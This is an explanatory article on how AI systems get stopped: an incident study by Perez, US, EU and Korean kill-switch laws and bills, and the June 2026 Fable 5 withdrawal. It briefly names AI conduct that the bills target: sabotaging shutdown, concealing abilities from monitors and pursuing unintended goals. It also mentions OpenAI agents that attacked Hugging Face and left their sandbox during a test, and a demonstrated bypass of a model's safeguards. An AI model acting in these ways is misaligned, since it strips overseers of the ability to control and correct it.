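Institutions were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after it began producing racist messages. The automatic cut-off, the closest to what most people imagine as a kill switch, was the rarest kind of stop.

The 972 incidents without a stop include many in which the harm ended almost immediately. In 2016, a shopping mall's security robot ran into a small child and then went back to its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that four out of five dangerous systems stayed in use.

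The models also classified the incidents by whether a stop would have been feasible. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have used an existing stop and did not. In 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them. In the other 126, somebody would have had to build the technology first. The models classed no incident as impossible to stop, but they counted a stop as possible even if the technology did not exist yet.

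These findings about feasibility are less reliable than the count of stops. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez reports a score of 0.32 for feasibility on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. This score implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 41% of the time:

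(0.60 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.32

Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, because different models often make the same mistakes. Perez checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and corrected five. He chose the 24 deliberately, so they do not give an error rate for the whole set.

The database also contains only incidents that became public. If somebody stops an agent before it does harm, there may be nothing to report, so the true share of systems that people stop could be higher. Few of the incidents involved agents, and Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents. The study is therefore weak evidence about fleets of software agents, though it suggests that often nobody has the authority to stop a system even when the technical means exist.

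### What existing and proposed laws require

Perez also examined forty documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, including laws, international agreements and company policies. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may restart.

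The share of seven in forty depends on which documents Perez included, and a company's voluntary policy cannot bind anyone else. The count also leaves out general laws that a government can apply to AI. No American law written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to stop a running system, but in June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two models offline.

Three bills in the US Congress would change the position:

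- The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July, would let the government order a stop.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns organisations' control over agents on their own networks. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, he and Representative Mike Lawler introduced it on 9 September.
- Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to build a kill switch. On 16 September Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill, but Senator Rand Paul objected, as A News reports in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection blocked the shortcut and did not defeat the bill.

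As of 4 October, the date of Perez's article, Congress had created no general power to stop AI systems. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

The table compares these bills with the laws in the European Union and South Korea and with an order that California's governor signed in September.

| Law or proposal | Who must be able to stop what | Who may order a stop | Restart |
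|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Providers must build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can halt them | Not specified, though another article requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to see certain risks | No conditions |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Intelligent information services, in an emergency | A government agency may request it | No complete rule |
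| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Large developers: their models and users' access to them | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No rule |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | Federal agencies and contractors: the access and actions of agents | The organisation itself | Not in the sponsors' description |
| AI Emergency Button Act (bill) | Developers that sell advanced models in the United States: those models | The developer | Not in the sponsor's description |
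| California's executive order | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Not among its main questions |

#### The European Union and South Korea

The EU AI Act requires that an overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. High-risk systems are those the Act subjects to stricter duties because of how people use them. The supplier's refund agents probably would not count, but its gas leak agents might.

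These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Perez finds that the Act does not specify who may order a halt, what evidence that person needs or who is liable for a wrongful stop. A stop button also helps little if its operator has no realistic way of noticing the fault. Perez cites Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people cannot perform the checks these policies expect of them.

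South Korea's law comes closer to naming who may order a stop, since its emergency shutdown depends on a request from a government agency. But a fleet of agents can do a lot of harm before an agency learns of the problem. This law is separate from South Korea's newer AI law, which has been in force since 22 January 2026.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act in detail

The House bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would not cover the energy supplier, but it might cover the developer of the supplier's model.

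A covered company would have to be able to stop the model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving dependent services to a backup.

The Secretary could order a stop after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

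- somebody or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- the system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence first and report to Congress afterwards. The company would have to preserve the model's files and operating records, tell affected users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not have its own shutdown button or direct access to the developer's servers. A company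 that violated these emergency rules could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, 25 days at the maximum penalty would equal a year's revenue from the system.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

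The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. A court might decide that the exclusion ended when the agents left their sandbox, but the bill doesn't settle this. The bill also gives the order no end date and sets no conditions for a restart, so a company that had corrected the fault would have no defined way to show that it could safely begin again.

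#### The other American proposals

The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, to explain how organisations can list their agents, verify who built them and withdraw their access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents. Gottheimer's office describes the standards as guidance for other organisations. An up-to-date list of agents would help whoever orders a stop.

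Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's executive order on 18 September. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that it gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend whether the law should require a kill switch for the most advanced models. The agencies also had to consider whether outsiders should test the switch regularly and whether independent auditors should work inside AI laboratories. When Newsom named the experts on 23 September, the headline referred to "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'", but the order only called for a recommendation on whether to require one. Any such requirement would need a change in state law.

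In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of position to growing public alarm.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The dispute over two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how much can depend on questions that a law leaves open. Anthropic had released the same underlying model in two forms. It removed some safeguards from Mythos 5 and released it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

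On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It cited national security but disclosed no specific finding. The order is unpublished and is known mainly from Anthropic's statement and press reports. President Trump had recognised the risks of advanced AI and agents in an executive order signed a week earlier. According to Perez, the executive order did not specify who may halt a model and gave the Commerce Department no legal basis for its action.

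Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts". The two sides did not dispute that Anthropic could switch the models off, but they disagreed about who was entitled to decide, what evidence was enough and whose judgement of the model's safety should prevail.

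Anthropic restored access on 30 June and 1 July, once its new filter blocked the demonstrated method. Tying the return to a testable technical condition was better than picking a date in advance. But without the government's findings, outsiders cannot judge whether the original risk justified almost three weeks without the models.

The government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI did so under protest and released the model on 9 July. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary agreements, so the delay was in effect a hold based on cooperation rather than a legal order.

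### Whether governments should have the power to stop

Supporters of a public power to order a stop argue that the company running a system has a financial reason to keep it running. Under Kennedy's bill, that company would decide whether to order a stop. According to a statement of support published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down.

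Companies' decisions to stop their own systems account for the largest group of stops in Perez's study. But the study cannot show how often companies saw a danger and carried on.

Speed is another argument for giving public officials the power to order a stop. A court usually holds a hearing first, while an official with clear authority can act on preliminary evidence, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. But the official has to know about the danger, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident. That is far too long for a fleet that sends 40 refunds a second. A public order is more likely to help when a company already knows about the problem and refuses to stop.

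The trigger also affects how early a government can act. The AI Kill Switch Act would require an incident to have already happened, although sabotage of a shutdown would count even if nobody had been hurt. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes another House bill, the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could prevent harm instead of responding to it, but officials would have to rely on predictions, and more of their stops would be mistaken.

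#### Wrongful stops and dependence

Opponents can point to the June case, in which the government stopped a widely used service without showing publicly that anyone had been harmed. Paul objected to Kennedy's bill partly because an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools for analysing prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this because another study could cause more delay.

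The more people depend on a model, the more a wrongful stop harms them. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about businesses that would lose a model to a government order. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses it by requiring the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backups or earlier versions. But an earlier version may have the same fault. Perez proposes fallbacks that do not depend on AI, such as the energy supplier's staffed telephone line for gas leaks.

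#### Political misuse

A government could also use a stopping power to punish a company it dislikes or to help a competitor. The June case does not show that this happened, but a secret order with undisclosed evidence would make such misuse hard to detect. Published reasons and quick review by an independent court would help, as would the narrow orders Perez recommends.

Politics could also keep a government from using the power when it should. In September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A Secretary of Homeland Security serving under a president with that view might hesitate to order a stop even if the evidence were strong. Perez therefore proposes several overlapping controls. Companies would have to stay able to stop a system at every point where this is possible. The government would have emergency authority over the infrastructure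 the system runs on, and regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence.

#### How long an order should last

The US Clean Air Act offers one model for limiting an emergency power. When a lawsuit is not practical, the environmental regulator may issue its own order for up to 60 days. A similar limit would have forced the government to justify a long withdrawal of Fable 5, though it would not have shortened the actual withdrawal.

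A stop order that expires automatically may restore AI agents' permission to act even if nobody has corrected the fault, whereas an expired lease takes that permission away. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for reviewing the order instead. A court would have to decide by then whether to continue the order, and the company could restart earlier if it met published conditions.
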